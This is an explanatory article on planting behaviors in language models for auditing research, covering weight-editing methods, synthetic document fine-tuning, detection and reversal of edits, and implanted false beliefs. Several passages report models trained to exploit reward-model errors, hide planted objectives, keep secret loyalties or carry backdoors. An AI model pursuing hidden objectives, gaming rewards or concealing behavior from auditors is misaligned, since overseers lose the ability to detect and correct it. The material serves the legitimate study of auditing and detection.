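# How the way a behavior is planted in a language model affects where it sits and how easily it is found

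## What is a planted behavior, and what can be measured about it inside a model?

A planted behavior is one that researchers have deliberately trained or edited into a language model, either to study it or to test whether a tool can find it. The model that carries the behavior is called a model organism, a term from biology. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic compared the work to recreating a disease in mice in order to understand it. Some planted behaviors are harmless. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models a preference for Italian food, a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions, and eight false facts about baking cakes. Others imitate failures that worry developers, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart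 and colleagues (2026) included both among the 14 behaviors they planted across 56 models.

Researchers plant behaviors because interpretability tools, which try to explain a network's behavior from its internal workings, produce claims that are hard to check. Suppose a tool applied to an ordinary chatbot returns the words "stocks" and "risk". The chatbot may be inclined to give reckless financial advice, or the tool may be picking up noise, and nobody knows which. If the behavior was planted, the researchers who planted it know what the tool should find. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, gave this as one reason to build such models, since researchers can learn which techniques catch a failure when they already know it exists.

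*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a blind test of whether investigators could find a planted objective. One team trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The training documents described 52 invented errors, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and later training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which is evidence that it had acquired a general objective and not just a list of habits. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

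Planting a behavior may leave traces that a naturally acquired behavior would lack, and a tool can score well by finding those traces. Szablewski and colleagues planted the same behaviors by seven methods and found that the tools' success depended strongly on which method was used. So a test result is hard to interpret without knowing what the planting changed.

The trigger of a planted behavior is the context that brings it out. For the submarine habit, this could be a question about the navy. The expression rate is the share of responses that show the behavior when the prompt contains a trigger. Leakage is when the behavior appears without a trigger. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when a specific trigger is present.

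### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding matrix can convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to predict the next token.

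Each layer adds to the stream through attention and then through an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", it carries information about the Needle to the final word, where the model must produce "Seattle". The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one or two weight matrices, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix, the down-projection, whose output is added to the stream.

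A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices, and they stay the same for every input until someone trains or edits the model. Activations are the numbers the matrices produce when the model processes a particular text. Planting a behavior changes the weights, but most tools in this field examine activations. A change that is easy to see in the weights may be hard to see in the activations, and vice versa.

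### Training stages and insertion routes

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with a much smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of responses, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses and learns from their scores, which may come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as one that verifies a mathematical answer. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, count DPO, a common preference method, as a form of RL. But DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, which another model may have written, and this difference matters for planting.

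A behavior can enter at any of these stages, or after all of them. The procedure that puts it in is the insertion route.

| Insertion route | What the experimenter supplies | How the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight editing | A fact or association to replace | A calculation alters chosen matrices directly |
| Transcript distillation | Chat transcripts that demonstrate the behavior | SFT on the transcripts |
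| Synthetic document fine-tuning | Generated articles, memos and the like that describe the behavior or assert the fact | Next-token training on the documents |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Response pairs in which the preferred one shows the behavior | Training makes the preferred response relatively more likely |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward for the behavior | Training makes the model's own rewarded responses more likely |
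| Altered pretraining data | Text carrying the behavior, inside the pretraining corpus | Ordinary pretraining |

Experimenters combine training methods. Marks and colleagues, for example, trained their reward-model exploiter on synthetic documents, then with SFT, then with RL. Experimenters also choose between post-hoc training, which adds the behavior to a finished model, and integrated training, which mixes it into one of the normal training stages. Most model organisms so far come from narrow fine-tuning, which is post-hoc training on data concentrated on the one behavior.

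### Few layers, few weights, few directions

"Localized" can mean different things when it describes how planting a behavior changes a model. The change may affect only some layers. It may be sparse, meaning that it affects only a few individual weights; Mukherjee and colleagues define update sparsity as the share of weights that training leaves unchanged. Or it may have low rank, which needs a longer explanation.

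A weight matrix turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. The rank of a change to the matrix is the number of independent patterns in which the change can move the output. Take a matrix of four rows and four columns, and two possible changes to it:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&0&0\\0&0.1&0&0\\0&0&0.1&0\\0&0&0&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

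Change $A$ touches all 16 entries, so its update sparsity is zero. Yet it can only do one thing. Given the input (1, 1, 1, 1) it raises every output by 0.4; given (3, −1, −1, −1) it does nothing, because the inputs sum to zero. Whatever the input, the four outputs move together by the same amount. $A$ has rank one. Change $D$ touches 4 entries of 16, for an update sparsity of 75%, but it moves each output in proportion to its own input, and so the outputs can shift in any combination at all. $D$ has rank 4, the highest possible. (Changing a single entry would be both sparse and rank one.)

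Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, each with an input direction and an output direction (the singular vectors) and a strength (the singular value). $A$ consists of one piece with strength 0.4, and $D$ consists of four pieces with strength 0.1 each. The rank is the number of pieces with nonzero strength. It can be misleading because it counts even tiny strengths. For example, a change with strengths 10, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has full rank, though almost all of it lies along one direction.

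Like $D$, a real update can be sparse and nearly full-rank without being confined to particular layers. In the open 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3, Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO left 81.4% of weights unchanged, while the updates to individual matrices had on average 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. The changes were spread about evenly across all layers, except in the small normalization parameters, which hardly changed. *GeoRA* (2026), which examined RL with automatically checkable rewards, reports that most of the strength of such an update lies in a few leading directions, which I don't think contradicts the finding of high rank.

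 Counting directions and weighing them are different measurements, and a full-rank update can still be very lopsided.

Counts of unchanged weights can also mislead. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a number format with so few significant digits that the next value it can store after 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 therefore leaves the stored value unchanged, while adding it to a weight of 0.01 does change it. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the updates larger by raising the learning rate, and the apparent sparsity largely disappeared. They also object to the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used to decide whether two weights are equal. With that tolerance, a 5% change to a weight of 0.0001 counts as no change.

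Experimenters sometimes choose a low-rank change by using LoRA, a very common fine-tuning method. LoRA freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and learns a change of the form $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r=16$, it trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The product still generally changes every entry, as in the first matrix above. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA produces strong singular vectors that resemble none in the original matrix, which they call intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning almost never produced these among the ten strongest directions, even where the two methods reached the same accuracy on the task. This effect faded at very high rank. Two model organisms trained on identical data can therefore have different weights because only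 one was trained with LoRA.

### What the behavior depends on, survives and reveals

Everything so far describes the change to the weights. To find which components the behavior runs through when the model is working, researchers intervene in its computation. Causal tracing, a method for locating facts, starts from a prompt such as the one about the Space Needle. The experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, which in one example cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copy activations from the undisturbed run back in, one position and a few layers at a time. If the probability recovers, those activations carry the fact.

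*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing a fact to particular layers does little to predict where editing it will work. The paper tested 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, using ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to the down-projection of one MLP layer. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result for the fact in question raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked well at nearly every layer tested, including layers where tracing found little. An experimenter therefore can't infer where a fact ordinarily resides from knowing exactly which matrix changed, or the reverse.

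How robust a planted behavior is depends on the intervention. The behavior may survive further training but disappear when someone removes a single direction from the activations, or the other way round. Behaviors often depend only partly on the component removed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), removing a constant shift that fine-tuning had introduced made models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text.

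Detectability also depends on the tool, the access to the model, and who is using the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to stop admitting to the planted behaviors. The behaviors remained, but asking about them became a much less effective way to find them. They also gave tools to an investigator agent, a language model that probes the target model and guesses what is hidden. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did not help the agent, because it ignored the evidence, could not separate it from noise, or drew the wrong hypothesis from it.

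### Tools for reading a model

Many of the experiments rely on model diffing, or finding what training changed in a model by comparing it with a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. The simplest method runs both models on the same text and subtracts one model's activations from the other's to get the activation difference.

A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers train it on labeled examples, so they must already have an idea of what they are looking for. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, though the model may not use it.

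The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the unembedding matrix as if it were the last layer, giving a ranked list of tokens. Its weakness is that layers need not encode information in the same way, and readings from early layers are often gibberish. The Jacobian lens corrects for this. For each layer $\ell$ it estimates how a small change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ at position $t$ affects the final stream at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts:

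$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ before unembedding it gives the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the same as the logit lens. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the network, and the basic version of the method can only identify concepts that fit in a single token.

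In activation steering, the experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream while the model writes and looks at how the text changes. The vector may come from contrasting prompts, for instance honest and dishonest answers, or from the difference between the model's activations before and after training. In the second case, steering exaggerates whatever training changed.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature matches a recognizable concept. The fastest team in the blind game used a sparse autoencoder to find the training documents that revealed the planted behavior, although Marks and colleagues note that a simpler search by text similarity could have found them too.

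An activation oracle is a copy of the model, fine-tuned to answer questions in ordinary language about activations inserted into its own residual stream. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples: questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classifications, and guesses at the words before or after a passage. They then tested it on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone, as any reader could. The secret-word test is less open to this objection because the word does not appear in the prompt.

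Each of these tools has a form that works without a reference model. Probes don't need one, and the two lenses, sparse autoencoders and oracles accept either plain activations or activation differences. Steering needs one only when its vector is an activation difference. A reference is easy to get for a model organism because the experimenter kept the model from before the behavior was planted. Szablewski and colleagues observe that many frontier models have no such natural reference.

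## What does editing the weights directly leave behind?

To plant a fact by weight editing, an experimenter picks one association, say between Marie Curie and radium, calculates a change to one or a few of the model's weight matrices, and adds it, without training the model on examples of the new fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing), and the other main methods in this section build on it. Part of ROME's appeal was precision. When Meng's group instead fine-tuned GPT-J on a new fact, the model gave the new answer every time but also got nearly 90% of the test questions about neighboring subjects wrong.

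### Finding the place and reading a matrix as a memory

ROME and its successors are locate-then-edit methods that use causal tracing for the locating step. Averaged over many facts, restoring MLP outputs in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in "The Space Needle") recovers the most probability for the correct answer. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a two-layer toy transformer, where the first MLP scored higher than the second. Editors usually choose a layer from the averages and use it for every fact, rather than tracing each fact before changing it. Hase and colleagues note that for GPT-J this is layer 6.

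The editing step treats the MLP's down-projection, here called $W$, as a memory. Its input is a key $k$ and its output $Wk$ is the value stored under that key. At the last token of the subject, the key identifies the subject and the value carries what the MLP adds about it. This is a general property of matrices, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) uses it to apply ROME to a language model that isn't a transformer. To make a model answer "krypton" where it used to answer "radium", ROME goes through three steps:

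1. Run the model on a prompt about Curie and record the input to $W$ at the last subject token. This is the key $k^*$.
2. Hold all the weights fixed and use gradient descent to find an output vector $v^*$ which, put in place of the normal output of $W$ at that position, makes the model answer "krypton".
3. Change $W$ so that $k^*$ now produces $v^*$.

The only optimization is in step 2, and it adjusts an activation. The change to the weights then follows from a formula.

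### The rank-one update

Infinitely many matrices send $k^*$ to $v^*$. ROME picks the one that disturbs other keys least. Let $C$ be the average of $kk^\top$ over the keys that ordinary text produces, so that $C$ records which directions those keys use and how heavily. Adding a change $\Delta$ to $W$ shifts the outputs for ordinary keys by an average squared amount of $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^\top)$. Minimizing this while requiring $\Delta k^*=v^*-Wk^*$ gives the condition $\Delta C=\Lambda k^{*\top}$ for some column vector $\Lambda$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ and solving for $\Lambda$ gives ROME's update:

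$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v^*-Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

The update is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so its rank is one. The column $\Lambda$ sets the direction in which the output moves, and the row sets how far it moves for each key.

Take $W$ and $C$ both equal to the 2 by 2 identity matrix, with $k^*=(1,0)$ and $v^*=(0,2)$. Before the edit, the key comes out unchanged as (1, 0). The output has to move by $(0,2)-(1,0)=(-1,2)$, and the denominator is 1, so

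$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 0) now produces (0, 2), as intended. The key (0, 1) still produces (0, 1) because it is perpendicular to (1, 0). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to produce (0.6, 0.8), now also produces (0, 2). The exact match with $v^*$ is a coincidence of these numbers. In general, the edit changes a key's output in proportion to the key's overlap with $k^*$, which is 0.6 here. If the edit links Marie Curie to krypton, a subject with a similar key could also become partly linked to krypton.

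With a realistic $C$, the overlap depends on how heavily ordinary keys use each direction. Suppose $k^*=(1,1)$ and ordinary keys use the first direction far more than the second, so that $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. The row vector divided by the denominator is then (0.1, 0.9). A key of (1, 0) receives a tenth of the change and a key of (0, 1) receives nine tenths, whereas each would receive half if $C$ were the identity. ROME therefore concentrates the edit in directions that ordinary text seldom uses. Some later accounts, including *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), omit $C$ from the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to the identity.

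### Thousands of edits: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which the same group presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), handles about a hundred times as many edits as earlier methods could. It stacks the new keys into a matrix $K_1$ and the target values into $V_1$, and calculates

$$\Delta=(V_1-WK_1)K_1^\top\,(\lambda C+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

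where $\lambda$ sets how much weight to give existing keys. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods pursue the same goal with different strictness. ROME insists that the new key produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT accepts the best compromise between new facts and old ones. In the worked example with $\lambda=1$, MEMIT's formula moves the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 1). This fits a finding in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), where ROME's edits always took and MEMIT's sometimes did not.

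MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. It calculates the total change needed in the residual stream at the last edited layer, then edits the layers in order, starting from the lowest. At each layer, it divides the change still needed by the number of layers not yet edited. In GPT-J, the edited layers are 3 to 8, according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), so layer 3 contributes a sixth of the total change, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and layer 8 the remainder.

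Both methods degrade a model as edits pile up one after another. In *Model Editing at Scale*, MEMIT lasted longer before the damage became severe, while a single ROME edit could sometimes cripple the model. Junfeng Fang and colleagues designed AlphaEdit to prevent this. AlphaEdit collects the keys of facts to preserve in a matrix $K_0$ and finds the directions perpendicular to all of them, known as the null space. A projection matrix $P$ then strips out every other direction from the update. Since $PK_0=0$,

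$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

and the preserved keys produce the same outputs as before, however large the edit.

In the 2 by 2 example, suppose AlphaEdit protects the key (0.6, 0.8), the one that ROME disturbed. The only perpendicular direction is (0.8, −0.6). Leaving aside the terms that AlphaEdit adds to limit the size of the update and protect earlier edits, the result is

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\2&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

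This matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 2) and maps (0.6, 0.8) to itself. But the key (0, 1), whose output ROME left unchanged, now produces (0.75, −0.5). Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to avoid collisions, but the guarantee still covers only the keys someone put in $K_0$.

Suresh and Hariharan found that after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, Llama3-8B gave the new answer for about 99% of the edited facts, but its score on questions about neighboring subjects fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. In GPT-J the same score fell from 83.4% to 75.7%. Performance held up to 3,000 edits, as Fang's group had reported, but deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and their refusals of unsafe requests. So even the most careful of these editing methods changes more than the targeted fact, which matters if researchers want to treat an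 edited model as the original plus one known difference.

### What happens to the old fact

There is evidence that models can retrieve a fact through several redundant pathways, which makes it hard to explain how changing one layer could override them all. This casts doubt on the memory picture, in which an edit overwrites the old value. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the old fact survives by trying to recover it without restoring any of the original weights.

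They used CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false edits, on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). For ROME, they made each edit to a fresh copy of the model, which gave them thousands of versions of one matrix. They trained a single mask of ones and zeros on 3,000 of these versions and tested it on 1,700 others from the same ten relations, such as a person's native language. Multiplying an edited matrix by the mask keeps some weights and zeroes the rest. The training rewarded masks that made the original answer more probable than the new one, penalized masks that removed more than 10% of the weights, and kept the model's other outputs close to the original model's. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts at once, trained the mask on the last edited layer only, and tested it on another 1,000 facts.

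A mask trained on some edits mostly worked on others, which would not happen if every edit worked through its own set of weights. Before masking, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The table gives the results for edits not used to train the mask. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Editor | Model | Weights set to zero in the masked layer | Original answer beats the new one | Top answer matches the original model's | Perplexity: original, edited, masked |
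|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

The mask was not trained on these old facts, so it cannot be supplying them itself. The model must still hold them, either in the layers that the edit did not change or in the weights that the mask did not remove. But some of what the mask learned seems specific to the relations it was trained on. On ROME edits from ten other relations, its success rate was 77% in GPT-2 XL but only 59% in LLaMA-3.2.

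Holmov and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2, using the logit lens to measure how much each layer's attention and MLP add to the score of an answer. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP at the edited layer contributed 35 times its usual amount, and attention in later layers then contributed far more than usual to the new answer. LLaMA-3.2 had a smaller jump at the edited layer and a sharp rise in attention around layers 19 to 21. The contributions of later MLPs followed roughly the same pattern for old and new answers. The mask removed the attention spikes and left most of the MLP contributions as they were. On this account, an edit adds a signal so strong that later attention layers copy it forward and outweigh the old answer. The edited models also give their answers unusually high probabilities. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer was 0.045 for original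 facts and 0.87 for facts edited with ROME, presumably because step 2 of the method searches for a value that makes the new answer as likely as possible.

The paper also claims that every edit needs this mechanism to suppress the old fact, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the old fact survives. With the mask active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so more than a third of the edits still succeeded. The mask is also not the only way to break an edit, since zeroing the 30% of weights that ROME had changed most reversed over 90% of edits in both models.

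### Why the edit site is not the storage site

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng's group used successful edits as evidence about where facts are stored. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalized best in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found its strongest effects. The group concluded that the MLPs in those layers store the facts.

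That agreement is between averages. Hase and colleagues checked individual facts and found, as the previous section described, that a fact's tracing result barely predicts which layer is best for editing it. Both findings can be true, because tracing may peak in the middle layers for most facts, and those layers may be good places to edit them, even if a fact that traces to layer 15 is just as easy to change at layer 6.

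If Holmov and colleagues are right about overattention, it would explain how an edit can work without reaching the place where the model keeps the old fact. The edit only needs to write a strong enough signal into the residual stream for later layers to pick up, and it could do this at many layers. A successful edit at layer 6 shows that layer 6 can control the answer. To learn where the answer normally comes from, a researcher would have to intervene on the unedited model.

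This limits what we can learn about localization tools from edited models. An experimenter knows which matrix carries the change and can fairly test whether a tool finds it. But the experimenter doesn't know where the fact is stored in the edited model, so they can't check a tool's answer to that question.

### Detecting and undoing an edit

A signal this strong should be easy to detect, and for some editing methods it is. In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Paul Youssef and colleagues edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with four methods, then trained a classifier to tell edited facts from unedited ones. The classifier used the final layer's activation at the last token of a reworded prompt, along with the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They trained it on only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. They report its accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged facts that are edits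 with the share of edits that the classifier flags.

Across two datasets and both models, the classifier's F1 ranged from 90.7% to 98.0% for ROME and from 74.2% to 88.7% for MEMIT. The other two editors, MEND and MALMEN, use a separate network trained to predict suitable weight changes. Their edits were harder to detect, with F1 ranging from 53.6% to 81.4% for MEND and from 62.0% to 76.0% for MALMEN. Youssef's group also trained the same classifier on the same facts in the unedited models. It scored between 46% and 50%, so it wasn't just recognizing odd facts. The same false fact in the same model can therefore be easy or fairly hard to detect, depending on the editor.

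Classifiers using only activations detected ROME edits in GPT-J with an F1 of 96.8% on the question-answering dataset, but did no better than chance at detecting MALMEN edits on the same data. Edited and unedited facts became separable only after the edited layers, which is consistent with the edit changing activations from that point onward. A classifier trained on an edited base model also worked on edited versions of its instruction-tuned counterpart. However, Youssef's group assumed that the investigator knows which editing method to look for, and they included only successful edits.

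Edits can also be detected in the weights themselves. Every row of a rank-one update is a multiple of the same vector, so adding the update pulls the rows of the edited matrix toward one line. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), Youssef's group used this property to identify the edited layer, and used the edited matrix to work out which relation the edit had changed, such as a person's place of birth. The same concentration makes edits reversible. Singular value decomposition of the edited matrix tends to put the edit among the strongest components, and deleting those components moves the model's answers back toward what they were.

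Deleting the strongest singular vectors removes every edit at once. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to undo only chosen edits by shrinking individual entries within those vectors. They made 100 edits and tried to reverse 50 of them without access to the original model. For ROME in GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, the model's top prediction matched the original model's for 96% of the reversed facts, up from 21% before reversal, and 74% of the remaining edits kept their edited prediction. AlphaEdit in LLaMA3-8B was much harder to reverse selectively. Only 50% of the reversed facts returned to the original prediction, and 57% of the other edits kept theirs. Deleting the strongest vectors did no better on the reversed facts, at 51%, so not every locate-then-edit change is confined to a few directions.

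### Does an edited fact behave like a learned one?

Holmov and colleagues point out that edits fail to spread to related facts. After an edit that changes the capital of France to Lyon, for example, the model ought to revise its answers about where the president works. An edit can also fail when the sentence is reversed. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" require separate edits, which makes sense if the key comes from the subject of the sentence.

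In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) turned this into a broader test of "belief depth", the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. Belief depth has three parts: whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether the fact withstands challenge, and whether the model's activations represent it the way they represent true statements.

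They planted 24 false facts of varying plausibility, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct:

- Events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Nothing in the training data contradicts these.
- Events before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
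- Egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

For each fact, the researchers wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, then compared three ways of planting it. For prompting, the language model Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence claims and edited each one into the model separately. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents consistent with the description, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

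Editing often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. One planted fact was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. None of these requests mentions the planted fact, but the response to each should change if the model has absorbed it. The AlphaEdit models mostly didn't answer in line with the false fact. Prompted and document-trained models generally did, though less so for egregious facts in the practical tasks.

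To test robustness, the researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false fact, and had a second language model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, and facts edited in with AlphaEdit also failed under pressure. Document-trained models kept all but some of the least plausible facts, and in the debates they often argued back with details from their training documents. In a separate experiment on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, document-trained facts survived up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning with no consistent decline.

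**Resemblance to genuine knowledge.** Slocum's group trained linear probes on layer 35 of the edited 70B model, using 200 true-or-false items of general knowledge. They then counted how often a probe classified a planted claim as true and the corresponding real fact as false. Facts planted by prompting or documents usually passed this test, except for the most egregious. However, the same models readily abandoned the prompted facts when challenged, so a standard truth probe can classify a claim as true even when the model will drop it within a few turns of conversation.

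A harder test was whether a linear probe could separate planted falsehoods from truths. The researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not planted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on layer 15 using the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. They included planted true facts so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing planted material. The probes identified most of the false facts, whichever method had planted them. The exceptions were among the most plausible facts planted by documents: all of those about events after the end of the training data, and three of the five about earlier events.

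A probe that separates planted facts from real ones may be detecting something other than disbelief. Slocum's group examined one of these probes with a sparse autoencoder and found features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that. Such an artifact is still a problem for anyone testing an auditing tool, and it affects models trained on documents as well as edited ones.

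Training on documents also failed to plant some implausible facts securely. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it when solving physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to critique a passage containing it. Plausibility, measured as the probability that the untrained model gave to the false answer, accounted for about 60% of the variance in success between facts on most of the tests.

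### Edited facts as stand-ins for learned behavior

Slocum's group has evidence that the small size of the change is not what makes edits shallow. They repeated document training with LoRA at rank one, so each adapted matrix could change in only one direction, as with ROME. After one pass through the documents, the fact was implanted much less well than at their usual rank of 64, but after ten passes it was strongly implanted. A very narrow update can therefore carry a well-integrated fact if training on varied documents has shaped it. ROME's update comes from one key and one value, with nothing to make the model consistent elsewhere.

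The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which replaces one short association with another, because a long narrative was awkward to split into such associations. The model could not connect a claim that lacked context ("The amendment passed by 52%-48%") to the others. When a claim included enough context, the activation at the end of the subject carried information about the whole phrase, and the edit became tied to that phrase. Generating more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help. AlphaEdit's poor results therefore show that current editors can't plant a complex fact deeply, but they are weaker evidence about simple facts. Holmov tested simple facts, though not with AlphaEdit, and also found that the old answer remained beneath the edit.

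A detector can succeed on ROME-edited models by picking up an abnormally confident answer, a surge of attention after one layer, or a dominant direction in one matrix. These studies give no reason to expect the same features in a behavior learned through ordinary training, so high scores on ROME edits are weak evidence that a tool would find one. High scores don't even carry over to other editing methods, since scores on MALMEN edits are much lower. Edited models are better suited to the narrower job of checking whether a model-diffing tool can find a small change whose location the experimenter knows.

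All of this evidence concerns factual claims. A fact has a subject, which supplies the key that ROME needs. A habit such as flattering the user has no subject token and no single answer to replace, so it isn't clear what an experimenter would edit. Backdoors are closer to facts, since a trigger can serve as the subject, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* cites BadEdit, a method that plants them this way. Slocum's group studied only isolated factual beliefs and name interconnected belief systems and beliefs about values as open questions, so the advantage of documents over edits may not extend to a model's goals or habits.

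## Why is narrow supervised fine-tuning easy to read, and does diluting the data help?

ROME calculates a change for one key and is designed to leave the others unaffected. Supervised fine-tuning has no such limit and adjusts the weights in whatever way makes the training text more probable. When all of that text concerns one subject, a change that acts on every input will help. For example, a model trained only on documents about cakes can improve its predictions by giving baking words slightly more probability everywhere. That makes it worse at predicting text about anything else, but the training data contain no such text, so the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) doesn't rise.

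A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose a model expects 2% of the words near the start of a document to be baking words, which is right for ordinary text, while in the fine-tuning documents the share is 10%. Let training add a constant $c$ to the log-odds of a baking word, whatever the context. If $p$ is the predicted probability and $f$ the actual frequency, the average loss $L$ changes with $c$ at the rate

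$$\frac{dL}{dc}=p-f=0.02-0.10=-0.08$$

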